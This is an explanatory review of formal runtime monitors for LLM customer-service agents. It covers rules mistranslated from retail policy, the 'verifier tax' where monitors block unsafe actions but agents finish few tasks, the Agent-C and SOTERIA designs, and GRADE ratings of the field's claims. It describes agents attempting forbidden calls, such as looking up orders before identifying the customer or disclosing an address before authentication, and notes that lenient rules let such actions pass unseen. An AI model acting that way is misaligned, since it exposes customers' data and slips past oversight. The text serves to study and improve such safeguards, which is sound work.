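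Small differences between a policy and its formal version are easy to miss. The retail policy that Kamath and colleagues use lets customers confirm their identity by email address or by name and postcode, but the rule printed in their paper includes only the email search. Used alone, that rule would block an agent that had properly identified a customer by name and postcode. The policy also allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula for this part checks whether the name of the payment method contains the words "gift card", but not whether the customer already has such a card. The refund tool may check this separately.

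### Blocking actions without finishing tasks

Even a correct rule may not lead to a good outcome. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. The review calls this gap the "verifier tax". The monitor judged one action at a time, and blocking an action did not show the agent what to do instead.

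The study used two fairly small open-weight models, and no one has replicated its exact figures. Dantas and colleagues mention two other benchmarks that found a similar gap between acting safely and finishing tasks. On one, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably. Results from Agent-C and SOTERIA also suggest that the gap is not inevitable. When Agent-C blocks a forbidden action, it has the model propose a permitted one, while SOTERIA gives the model a verified plan to return to. With GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, SOTERIA completed 60% of the airline tasks and 35% of the retail ones. These comparisons are loose because the studies used different models, rules and benchmark versions.

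Dantas and colleagues rated nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a system that medical researchers developed for judging evidence. Seven of the nine, including the claims about translation and the verifier tax, received the lowest rating, "Very Low". This rating means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one, not that the claim is probably false. Claims usually received it because they rested on a single study, covered a narrow set of tasks or lacked a measure of uncertainty. Even these ratings were generous, because the team started each claim at the highest level and then lowered it, whereas reviewers using GRADE normally start observational studies at "Low".

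One person selected the review's studies, and the records of individual decisions no longer exist. When the reviewers repeated their search in September 2026, they found only 13 of the original 38 studies. They also found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed, although they were available at the time. The figures of 24.8% and 5% are therefore better read as warnings of what can go wrong than as estimates of how often it does.

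### Why the call was blocked, and why the agent tried it

When Agent-C blocks a call, the rule and the record together explain why. For example, a log entry could show that the agent tried to look up an order without first identifying its owner. This explanation is complete because the solver used only the rule and the record. Readers can also infer from it that the call would have gone ahead if the agent had identified the owner first. Unlike an explanation of a neural network's decision, it takes one solver call to produce and uses words that a shop manager already knows.

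Such an explanation can also expose a mistake in the rule. If a customer has confirmed their name and postcode, and the manager reads in the log that the agent blocked their request because there was no email search, the manager can see that the rule is too strict. Rules that are too lenient are harder to discover this way. An agent that discloses an address and authenticates the customer afterwards satisfies the mistranslated formula, so the system doesn't block it or produce an explanation.

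An engineer cannot tell from the log why the language model attempted the forbidden call. The model may have overlooked the policy, misunderstood it, or given more weight to an insistent customer. In all three cases, the log would contain the same tool calls, and the solver would block the forbidden one for the same reason. To find out which happened, the engineer would have to experiment on the model, for example by repeating the conversation with a clearer policy or a more patient customer and checking whether the model still tried to look up the order.
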